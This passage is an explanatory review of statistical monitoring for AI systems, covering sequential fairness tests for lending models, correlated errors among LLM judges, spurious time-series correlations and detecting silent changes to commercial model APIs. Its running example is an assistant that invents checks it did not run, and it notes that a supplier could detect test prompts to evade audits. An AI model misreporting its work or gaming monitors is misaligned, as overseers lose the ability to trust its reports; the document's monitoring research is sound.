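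Betting detects a gap much faster than the wide interval does. With the best fixed bet, detecting a gap of 60% against 50% takes about 300 pairs, or three days. To allow a tolerance ε of five points, the auditor splits the money between two games, one for each direction, and subtracts ε from the difference inside each bet. The alarm then takes about 1,460 pairs, or 15 days, compared with 153 days for the interval. Detection takes longer if the auditor has to learn the bet from the data. With a tolerance, the auditor must also keep the bet λ at or above zero, because the negative bets in the paper's stated range would make money on a perfectly equal system and so cause false alarms.

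Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with permutation tests on successive batches, using models trained on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating the permutation test without a correction produced far too many false alarms. Halving the significance level for each new batch controlled false alarms when the data were exchangeable, but usually made the permutation test slower to detect unequal treatment than the betting test. A well-planned group-sequential test would have been a stronger competitor, because halving is a harsh correction. It reduces a 5% level to 0.16% by the fifth batch, whereas Pocock's design with five looks allows 1.58% at each.

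They also prove a limit on the expected time to an alarm when a lasting gap of at least Δ appears after n steps. It is of the order of

n + (1/Δ²) ln[1/(Δ²α)]

where α is the false-alarm limit. The formula leaves out a constant factor, which multiplies n as well, so it doesn't exclude a delay proportional to the time already run. A lender that expects drift should therefore keep starting new bets, as an e-detector does.

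### Late and missing labels

Equal opportunity depends on who would have repaid, and the lender may not learn this for years. Much of the theory ignores this delay. In the 2023 study of changing credit scores, Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that repayments can lag behind decisions but treat them as immediate. The lender can monitor demographic parity in the meantime and calculate equal opportunity once the loans have run their full term. Waiting for the full term matters because defaults can become known before repayments do.

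Rejected applicants are a harder problem, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. The lender sees repayment only for approved applicants, so the approval rate among known repayers is 100% in both groups and the measured gap is always zero.

An auditor can avoid this by testing the system on past cases with known outcomes, as Pitsiorlas and colleagues do. The result then applies only to those cases, which may not resemble current applicants. Alternatively, the lender can approve a small random share of the applications that the system rejects. Suppose the system approves 500 of 1,000 applicants from group B, and 450 of them repay. The lender also lends to a random 5% of the other 500, and 15 of those 25 people repay. Each of the 15 represents 20 rejected applicants, so about 300 of the 500 would have repaid. The system's approval rate among people who would repay is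 therefore about 450/750, or 60%.

Chugg and colleagues build such weights into their bets, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds if the lender knows the sampling probabilities. Large weights slow detection. Weighting cannot help if rejected applicants have no chance of a loan, because their cases never enter the data.

### Unknown groups and unknown causes

All these monitors require data on each applicant's group, which the lender may not have recorded. The AI system does not need this information, so an auditor can collect it separately. An auditor can also send test applications and choose the group stated in each one, but the results show only how the system treats those applications.

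Guessing people's groups, for example from their names, usually makes the gap look smaller. Suppose 10% of the people assigned to group A belong to B, and 30% of those assigned to group B belong to A. If the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, true approval rates of 60% and 50% would be measured as 59% and 53%, shrinking the gap from ten points to six. At the same number of pairs a day, distinguishing a six-point gap from the five-point tolerance with the wide interval would take about 11 years. If the guess uses something that also affects the decision, such as an address, the measured gap can instead be too large.

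Even an accurately measured gap does not show why the groups differ. Suppose the system approves 70% of small loans and 20% of large ones, regardless of the applicant's group. If 80% of group A but only 60% of group B ask for small loans, the approval rates are 60% and 50%, the same ten-point gap as before. The method of Chugg and colleagues can also test *conditional* parity, which compares only applicants who are alike on factors the auditor considers legitimate. In this example, the gap is zero among applicants for loans of the same size.

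Somebody still has to decide which factors are legitimate. If the lender's staff steer group B towards large loans, comparing applicants within each loan size hides the unequal treatment. Credit scores pose the same problem, because they may partly reflect the lender's earlier decisions. Each extra factor also divides the smaller group further, which slows detection. The lender can monitor the overall gap and use the conditional gaps to decide what to investigate after an alarm.

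## Do models fail together, and do their scores move together?

An operator who doubts one judge can take a majority vote of three. This works if the judges make different mistakes, because two correct votes outweigh a wrong one, but it achieves little if all three misjudge the same replies. When two scores rise together over several months, it is also unclear whether one is causing the other to rise or they are unrelated.

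Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they depend on each other. Two judges that are each right about 90% of replies will agree on 82% of yes-or-no verdicts even if their errors are independent, mostly because both are usually right. Shared errors are more informative, but hard questions produce them too. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each fail on 2% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. If they fail independently at each level of difficulty, both will fail on 8.0% of all questions. Each fails on 21% overall, so if we ignored difficulty, we would expect both to fail on only 4.4%. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.22 solely because some questions are harder than others.

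### Independence at equal difficulty

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, therefore test a narrower null hypothesis. Among questions of equal difficulty, knowing that one model failed should not help to predict whether the other did. They define a question's difficulty d as the share of the other models that fail on it, leaving out the two under test. A logistic regression then estimates each model's probability of failure at each difficulty. If these probabilities are pᵢ and pⱼ, independence predicts a joint failure with probability pᵢpⱼ. The *behavioral entanglement index* is the average over all questions of

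(1 − d) × (YᵢYⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)

where Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The factor 1 − d gives more weight to easy questions. If d and both probabilities are 0.1, a joint failure adds 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89, to the sum. If all three are 0.8, it adds only 0.07.

To see how large the index can get by chance, the researchers keep the difficulties fixed, draw each model's failures independently with the fitted probabilities, and recompute the index many times. They get the p-value by comparing the observed index with these simulated values, just as a permutation test compares it with values from shuffled data. With 18 models there are 153 pairs, so they also control the false discovery rate.

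Another measure, *cumulative information gain*, looks at whether two models that both fail also choose the same wrong answer. Some wrong answers attract everybody, so the test estimates the popularity of each one from the other models' failures. The sum of the squared popularities is c, the probability that two independent failures coincide. Each joint failure contributes

−ln c × (Z − c)

where Z is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and the measure is the total divided by the number of questions. With nine equally popular wrong answers, c is 0.11 and a match contributes 1.95.

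The estimate of c is probably too low for popular mistakes, because the method adds one to the count for every wrong answer. If five other models failed and all chose the same one of nine wrong answers, the estimate is only 0.22. A match on that answer is then treated as surprising although it was nearly certain, so the published p-values for this measure are likely to be too small.

Kuai and colleagues gave the 18 models 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The ten pairs with the most excess joint failures all consisted of Llama and Qwen models. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest index, 0.053, and also by far the highest score for identical wrong answers, 0.133. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, had the second-highest score for identical wrong answers, 0.053. The score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5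 was 0.047. All these results remained significant after the correction for multiple tests.

The dependence matters when one model judges another. On separate law and business questions, three judges tended to approve more wrong answers from models whose failures resembled their own. This leniency had rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 with the two measures, but only 0.06 with the plain error correlation. On mathematics problems, its correlation with the joint-failure index was 0.44, but squaring the index's weight, 1 − d, lowers this to 0.28, and leaving the weight out lowers it to 0.03. When Kuai and colleagues weighted three judges by independence as well as accuracy, the accuracy of the judges' combined verdicts rose only slightly, from 88.1% to 88.2%.

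### Whose failures define difficulty?

If all 18 models share a false belief, a question that touches on it simply looks difficult. The index detects only the dependence between two models beyond what they share with the rest. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) analysed 72 language models and found that allowing for question difficulty greatly reduced the apparent correlations and made some slightly negative. It also used the models' own answers to determine which questions counted as difficult.

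Outside measures of difficulty remove much less of the correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. The errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement, the correlation fell to 0.06, which is the part that human disagreement explains. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured difficulty by the failures of weaker models. After accounting for difficulty, the average correlation between pairs of leading models barely changed on one dataset, from 0.465 to 0.467, and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

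To find out whether two models share a hidden origin, an auditor should compare them with the rest of the population, as Kuai and colleagues do. An operator deciding how far to trust a panel's verdict needs the total correlation, because a wrong verdict does the same harm whether it comes from a hard question or from shared training data.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice would give 33% and 13%. Popular wrong answers account for some of the agreement above chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which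 have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

The effective number of equally good judges is their actual number divided by the design effect, as with paraphrased questions. Here the design effect depends on the average correlation between the judges' errors.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Three equally good models with that mean correlation are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models. Averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 15%, whereas averaging three independent models would reduce it by 67%. Spiro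 gives the effective number as about 1.3, but that is 1/0.77, the upper limit for any number of such models.

Some of the 0.77 correlation between the three models' errors must come from events that nobody could have predicted, rather than from shared misconceptions. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so the models' errors on a question all contain the same outcome. For example, suppose two forecasters know nothing about the events, and their answers vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.96.

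Averaging also does not remove a bias that all the models share. The three models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so their average forecast was 11 points too high.

A larger effective number does not guarantee a better panel. Hossain and colleagues had several panels choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
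|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.75 | 63% | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| The six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

The effective number is a count of judges of the panel's own quality, so a panel equivalent to 1.41 excellent judges can outperform one equivalent to 3.75 poor ones. Adding the small models introduces different mistakes, but also many more of them. The ten-judge panel also has ties, which count as errors.

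In several other tests, the panel did worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best one. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Combining models can still help if they are accurate and different, as *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found for AI forecasts on 113 questions.

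A unanimous verdict is also weaker evidence when the judges' errors are correlated. In Kohli's study, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time they all agreed. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

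Statistical tests go wrong in the same way when they count each judge's vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges compare good and bad answers in samples of 100 pairs. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that used one observation per pair. An operator with three judges should therefore combine their votes into one score per reply before running any of the tests in the earlier sections.

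### Why more answers from one model leave its bias intact

Asking the same judge many times is cheaper than hiring a panel, but it can remove only the part of the error that varies between answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured that part using *Fermi questions*, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models. On their scale an answer that is ten times too high has an error of 1. They split each error into

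μ + cⱼ + u

Here μ is the model's overall bias, cⱼ is the further error that all its answers to question j have in common, and u is the remainder, which differs from answer to answer. The average of N answers has the error μ + cⱼ plus the average of the u's. If the u's are independent, its expected squared error over all questions is

μ² + A + B/N

where A is the variance of cⱼ between questions and B is the variance of u. Only the last term shrinks as N grows. Suppose a model's answers to one question are centred on ten times the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on this scale. Averaging 30 of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, and the result is still about ten times too high.

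In the data, the u's of different answers to the same question were almost independent, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But cⱼ accounted for 91% of the variance in the typical model, so any two answers to a randomly chosen question are highly correlated, because both contain that question's cⱼ. Thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones and reduced the average error by only 1.7%. Had there been no bias on each question, they would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

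Different models also made similar errors. The correlation between two models' average errors on the questions was 0.83. It fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 after Fortuna and Bertalanič limited the influence of extreme quantities and removed the models' common tendency to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with their separate teams, but the mixture was not reliably better than its best member. Letting the models in a team debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left A almost unchanged, so the answers converged without becoming much more accurate. The models were fairly small and had no extended reasoning, and stronger ones may have a smaller shared error.

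Taking the majority of a judge's repeated yes-or-no verdicts can make a bias worse. A judge that is right 40% of the time on a certain kind of reply is right only 15% of the time when the operator takes the majority of 25 independent verdicts. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports such a case, in which GPT-OSS 20B's score on one task of checking altered mathematical solutions fell from 76% to 32% with majority voting. Repeating a judge is worthwhile when its verdicts are erratic, but finding a consistent mistake requires correct labels from another source.

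### Two scores followed over time

Suppose the operator also records how often the assistant's tools fail, and suspects that it invents checks when they do. *Cross-correlation* measures whether one score follows another after a delay. At lag k it is

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ₊ₖ − ȳ) / (n sₓ s_y)

where sₓ and s_y are the standard deviations of the two scores. If tool failures bring more invented checks three days later, r(k) should peak at k = 3. As on an autocorrelation plot, about one lag in twenty will look significant by chance when the two series are unrelated and neither is autocorrelated.

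Trends cause a much bigger problem. Suppose an unrelated score drifts upwards in the same way as the assistant's rate of invented checks, which rises by 0.1 percentage points a month for 20 months. With 15,000 replies a month, noise is small compared with the trends, so the two monthly series have a correlation of about 0.9 just because both went up.

This can happen even when scores don't follow a straight line. In a *random walk*, each value equals the previous one plus an independent step, so every change persists. A score could behave this way if the company kept making small changes to the system prompt and each one moved the score permanently. Udny Yule showed in 1926 that two independent random walks often have a large correlation, which he called "nonsense correlation". A random walk consists mainly of a few long swings, which can easily match or run opposite to those in another series.

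A longer record does not help, because it contains longer swings. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated 5,000 pairs of walks at each of three lengths (100, 500 and 2,000 steps). The standard deviation of the correlation was 0.49 at all three. At 2,000 steps, 39.7% of the pairs had a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. Replacing the values with their ranks reduced the problem only slightly, and 94.6% of the unrelated pairs were significant in a standard rank test at the 5% level. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) extends the result to a measure of non-linear dependence.

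The usual remedy is *differencing*, which means correlating the changes from one period to the next instead of the values. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, ran 100 simulations with independent random walks of 50 steps. Regressing one walk on another gave a result significant at the 5% level in 76 of them. With five unrelated walks as explanatory variables, the number rose to 96. Regressing the changes in one walk on the changes in another gave a significant result in only 8 runs, which is compatible with the 5% expected by chance.

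When the day-to-day noise is independent, differencing can hide a real but slow connection, because the difference between two such counts has twice the variance of one count. If the drift is steady, the operator can instead subtract a fitted straight line from each series. This does not work for a random walk, which still wanders after the subtraction. Granger and Newbold suggest analysing both the values and the changes and interpreting the results together.

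Series that always return to a fixed average cause a milder form of the problem. If neighbouring values have correlation f in one series and g in the other, the variance of the correlation between two independent series is about

(1/n) × (1 + fg)/(1 − fg)

With 60 days of data and f = g = 0.5, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 13% of the time. With f = g = 0.9, it gives one about half the time. The usual test is valid if either f or g is zero.

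This is why *pre-whitening* works. *Temporal correlation between malaria and rainfall in Sri Lanka* describes fitting an autoregressive model to the explanatory series, applying the same model to the other series, and cross-correlating the residuals. In a simulation of brain measurements, *Characterization and correction of the false-discovery rates in resting state connectivity* reports that pre-whitening reduced false positives from 75.2% to 4.1%. Pre-whitening also changes what the correlation measures, since each residual combines values from several days. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* therefore keeps the original correlation and corrects its standard error instead.

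### When one update moves both scores

Two scores can also move together because something else affects both. Suppose the company updates the assistant halfway through a 60-day record. The rate of invented checks rises from 5% to 7%, which is about two standard deviations of the daily count, and average reply length also rises by two of its standard deviations. Although the two scores are unrelated from day to day within each version, their correlation over the whole record is about 0.5, which would easily pass a significance test.

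This correlation is real, unlike one between two random walks, but it does not show that long replies cause false claims. Shortening the replies might have no effect on false claims. If the operator subtracts each version's average from that version's scores, the expected correlation falls to zero. Differencing the daily scores nearly removes it too, because the update affects only one of the 59 daily changes.

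Spiro's study contains a similar case. After the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasts on 179 open questions moved towards the answers that AI models would give (r = 0.20, p = 0.007), which could mean people had started to copy them. But new information had also been moving the human forecasts towards the truth, which the AI answers tended to be close to. After Spiro adjusted for this, the remaining effect was small and not significant (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so some copying remains possible.

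The operator can adjust this way only for recorded causes. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of up to 0.65 between answers that should have been independent, and traced it to runs that had used different versions of the prompt. Without a record of the versions, the answers would have seemed to influence one another.

Two scores can have a common cause even if one changes later than the other. An update may raise the rate of invented checks immediately and the number of complaints a week later, when users discover the errors. The same update may also change a third score that does not affect complaints, and that score would then seem to predict them.

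A 60-day record with one update contains only one event that moved both scores, however many replies the operator collects. With a record of 12 updates, the operator can better test whether the scores move together by correlating the change in one score at each update with the change in the other. For 12 pairs, the correlation must exceed 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. Updates that lengthen replies may also change other things, so to find out whether long replies cause false claims, the operator can instruct a single version of the assistant to answer briefly on a random half of the prompts and compare the rates of false claims in the two halves.

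## What has repeated testing of commercial models found?

Many companies that build on a language model rent it from a supplier. Their software sends prompts to an *API*, an interface for other programs, and gets back text with no proof of which model produced it. If the supplier changes the model in March and the assistant invents more checks in April, the operator may never learn that the model changed. Outsiders have been testing commercial models repeatedly since at least 2023, some to detect any change and others to detect a loss of quality.

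### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two dated versions each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it measured the effect of a known update. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

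The result for code was largely due to formatting. The June version wrapped its code in markers that display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the 50 problems and the March version 52%. The change was still a failure for anyone who fed the output straight into other software, since the prompt had asked for code only. Formatting could also make an older version look worse than it was. In a program that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, but in one example the March version found the right answer and gave it in a layout the program could not read.

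The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On a test of only primes, guessing "prime" gets a high score and guessing "composite" gets a low one, although neither habit involves working out the answer.

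Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The two results are compatible because the article excluded composites with a factor below 30. Only about one in twenty composites in the tested range has no factor that small, and the March version could recognise many of the rest, such as even numbers.

The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that request in the prompt, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. Most of the decline therefore came from a change in how the model responded to the request, and the test could not show whether the June version could still do the steps.

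An average score can also hide changes. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the change in GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions was noise. The answers differed in 27% of cases between March and June, while two runs of the same version differed in 2.8% of cases for March and 7.0% for June.

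### Comparing samples of text

A customer can test whether a model has changed at all without knowing the correct answers to the prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two sources' replies to the same prompts come from the same distribution. The sources can be, for example, a supplier's API and the published model it is supposed to be running, or one API at different times.

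The test needs a measure of similarity, called a *kernel*. Here it is the number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. The test statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is then

average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two replies from the old model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the new one. If an old reply and a new reply also match at 12 on average, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match at only 10, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

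Two samples of long replies may contain no exact duplicates, so the test compares replies position by position instead of counting identical ones. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, it had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as adding a hidden watermark to the text or *quantising* the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save money. It had much less power to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.

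In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints* (each one supplier's service for one model) that were supposed to serve Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. The test flagged 11 as different from Meta's versions and cost less than a dollar per audit. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) criticises the method because its power to detect quantisation of smaller models stayed below 20%, which is a serious weakness. Another criticism is that the distance between two copies of the same model could be large because suppliers run different software. A customer checking for a cheaper substitute would call this a false alarm, but a researcher who needs to reproduce an experiment would want to know about the software.

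### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These probabilities carry more information than the token the model picked, and Chauvin and colleagues use them to monitor models very cheaply. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities.

Because these numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, the method averages each token's log-probability over N requests before and N requests after a possible change. The statistic is the average absolute difference over all the tokens seen:

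S = (1/number of tokens) × Σ |average before − average after|

If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.52 and another's moves from −1.20 to −1.14, then S = (0.02 + 0.06)/2 = 0.04. When a token is missing from a reply's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list. The p-value again comes from a permutation test.

Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to compare how well methods detect small changes. It consists of 58 altered versions of a model, made by training it a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding noise to them. The smallest alterations are training for a single step and deleting one weight in 1,024. The researchers applied these alterations to five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and scored each method by its *AUC*. This is the probability that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger statistic than comparing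 the original with itself, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals for the first two overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the large advantage is in cost. The prices are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's rates. The tests used ten replies per prompt on each side of the comparison, so collecting a full set of new replies on this hourly schedule takes ten hours. An earlier project of this kind, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

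Log-probability tracking works only where the supplier returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, 23% of the endpoints that replied returned them. A supplier could also recognise the letter "x" as a test and use the old model only to answer it, although testing with other prompts could reveal the change.

### An alarm at 12 standard deviations

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months. Each time, they compared the latest 24 samples with the previous 24. They flagged a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, calculated from 100 earlier values.

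This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation, but even if the true rate were about 0.43 per endpoint per year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no changes.

Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the chance that S exceeds its average by 12 standard deviations can be as high as 1 in 145, which at one check an hour would allow a false alarm every six days on each endpoint. The chance would be negligible if S were normally distributed with a known average and spread, but neither condition holds here. The spread is also hard to estimate, because neighbouring values of S share nearly all their samples. One hundred hourly values contain only about three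 comparisons that have no data in common.

The actual false-alarm rate is probably far below one every six days, since the monitor flagged most endpoints at most once, but nobody has measured it. The threshold is a practical rule for picking out large jumps. It has no stated error rate, unlike the permutation test, which has one for a single planned comparison. It will also miss gradual drift, because the baseline is the previous 24 samples and shifts along with the drift.

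Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the suppliers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025, but none confirmed a particular change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

A customer who sees only text can get similar sensitivity by choosing prompts for which the top candidates for the next token are nearly tied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these *border inputs*. The model gives each candidate token a raw score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before it picks one. Suppose two tokens are tied and a small update puts one ahead by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which would take a very large sample to detect. At temperature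 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a handful of replies would show the difference.

Exact ties for the most likely next token should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and server noise make them common in practice. To find prompts that produce them, a tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that return more than one answer. This search succeeded on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how much effort went into it.

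In the simplest test, the monitor raises an alarm if any token appears in the reference sample and not in the new one, or the reverse. With k equally likely tokens, a reference sample of n₁ replies and a new sample of n₂, the chance of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

For two tokens, 50 reference replies and three new ones, this is 25%, because the three new replies are all the same a quarter of the time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average over five prompts and measure how far the proportions have moved. On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, this version had an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year with a full test every hour. The best competing text-only method scored 0.61 at the same price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

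They also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One is confirmed in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one on 29 January. Eight changes is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the hourly record, but the endpoints and alarm rules were different.

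### A change is not necessarily a decline

None of these methods measures whether the new replies are worse. One alarm in the hourly record came from an endpoint where the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. Gao and colleagues found that their distance explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. Two bad versions can be far apart because they fail in different ways.

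In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) audit resellers by asking for simple choices, such as a letter, a number or a colour, and comparing how often each answer comes up. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The method detected most substitutions among 16 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Luna, but for some models a minor change in settings also triggered an alarm.

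*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) retested a model under the same fixed version name and found that one component of its bias had halved while another had not changed. The model used extended reasoning on 59% of attempts in June and on 100% in the later tests. A customer who recorded only the version name would have missed these changes, and a single overall bias score might have hidden them too.

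A tester needs correct answers or human judgments to detect a decline, and human standards can shift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, although the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. Complaints alone are therefore weak evidence that a model has got worse.

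Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem but need error bars. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 everyday tasks on leading models every day. In the second half of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 kept swapping the top three places, which could happen without any of them changing. If 20 of 100 tasks are coin flips for a model, its daily score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so models one point apart will often swap places. In a July trial, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to get worse within days, and OpenAI reported changes to the model on 29 July, the day after the trial ended. This makes a real change more plausible, but there are only nine days of scores.

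Kaplan describes a larger shift, reported by Kirgis and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can change which version of the model runs under the name they tested. Kaplan also points out that neither this study nor the earlier ones on drift state the smallest change they could have detected.

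### Seventy-eight questions for Opus 5.5

LiveNerf, a hobbyist's public project, set out to test the common complaint that companies quietly weaken their models after launch (NinjaHawk, 2026, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*). The project began about two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so it could not detect any changes before then.

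NinjaHawk first asked the model 2,336 science, mathematics and general questions four times each. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt, and it was either right every time or wrong every time on about 97% of the questions. LiveNerf kept 78 questions that the model got right only some of the time.

A simple model of ability explains this choice. Let p be the chance of a right answer. In the usual logistic model, a small general loss of ability lowers p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the score. The information one answer gives about the loss is therefore proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for a question that the AI model gets right half the time and 0.0099 for one it gets right 99% of the time, so one answer to the first gives about as much information as 25 answers to the second.

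Four attempts are a rough filter, since a question with a 99% success rate still has a 4% chance of at least one miss. Questions with such chance misses look harder during selection than they are, and their scores will rise on retesting even if the model stays the same. The baseline must therefore come from new runs, and LiveNerf takes it from the first ten days of daily testing. Each change below has a standard error of 1.8 points, which is used to calculate the 95% intervals.

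| Period | Accuracy | Change from baseline | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | – | – |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 points | −2.8 to +4.2 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 points | −5.0 to +2.0 |

Neither change is significant, but the results from the last ten days are compatible with a decline of up to five points on these questions. The project planned to use a 99% confidence threshold, which requires a measured change of 2.58 standard errors of 1.8 points each, or about 4.6 points. A true decline of three points would pass that threshold in only about 18% of ten-day periods, and a decline of 4.6 points would pass in half of them. NinjaHawk puts the minimum detectable change at about 6.6 points. By the same calculation, the test would detect a change of that size 86% of the time. Halving the minimum detectable change would require 40-day periods instead of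 ten-day ones.

Deliberate changes to the model provide a comparison for declines of this size. Lowering its reasoning effort from high to medium reduced accuracy by 4.2 points, with a standard error of 3.9, and replacing it with the older Opus 5 reduced accuracy by 3.8 points, with a standard error of 6.3. If these estimates are right, ten days of testing would miss the first change about 60% of the time and the second about two-thirds of the time.

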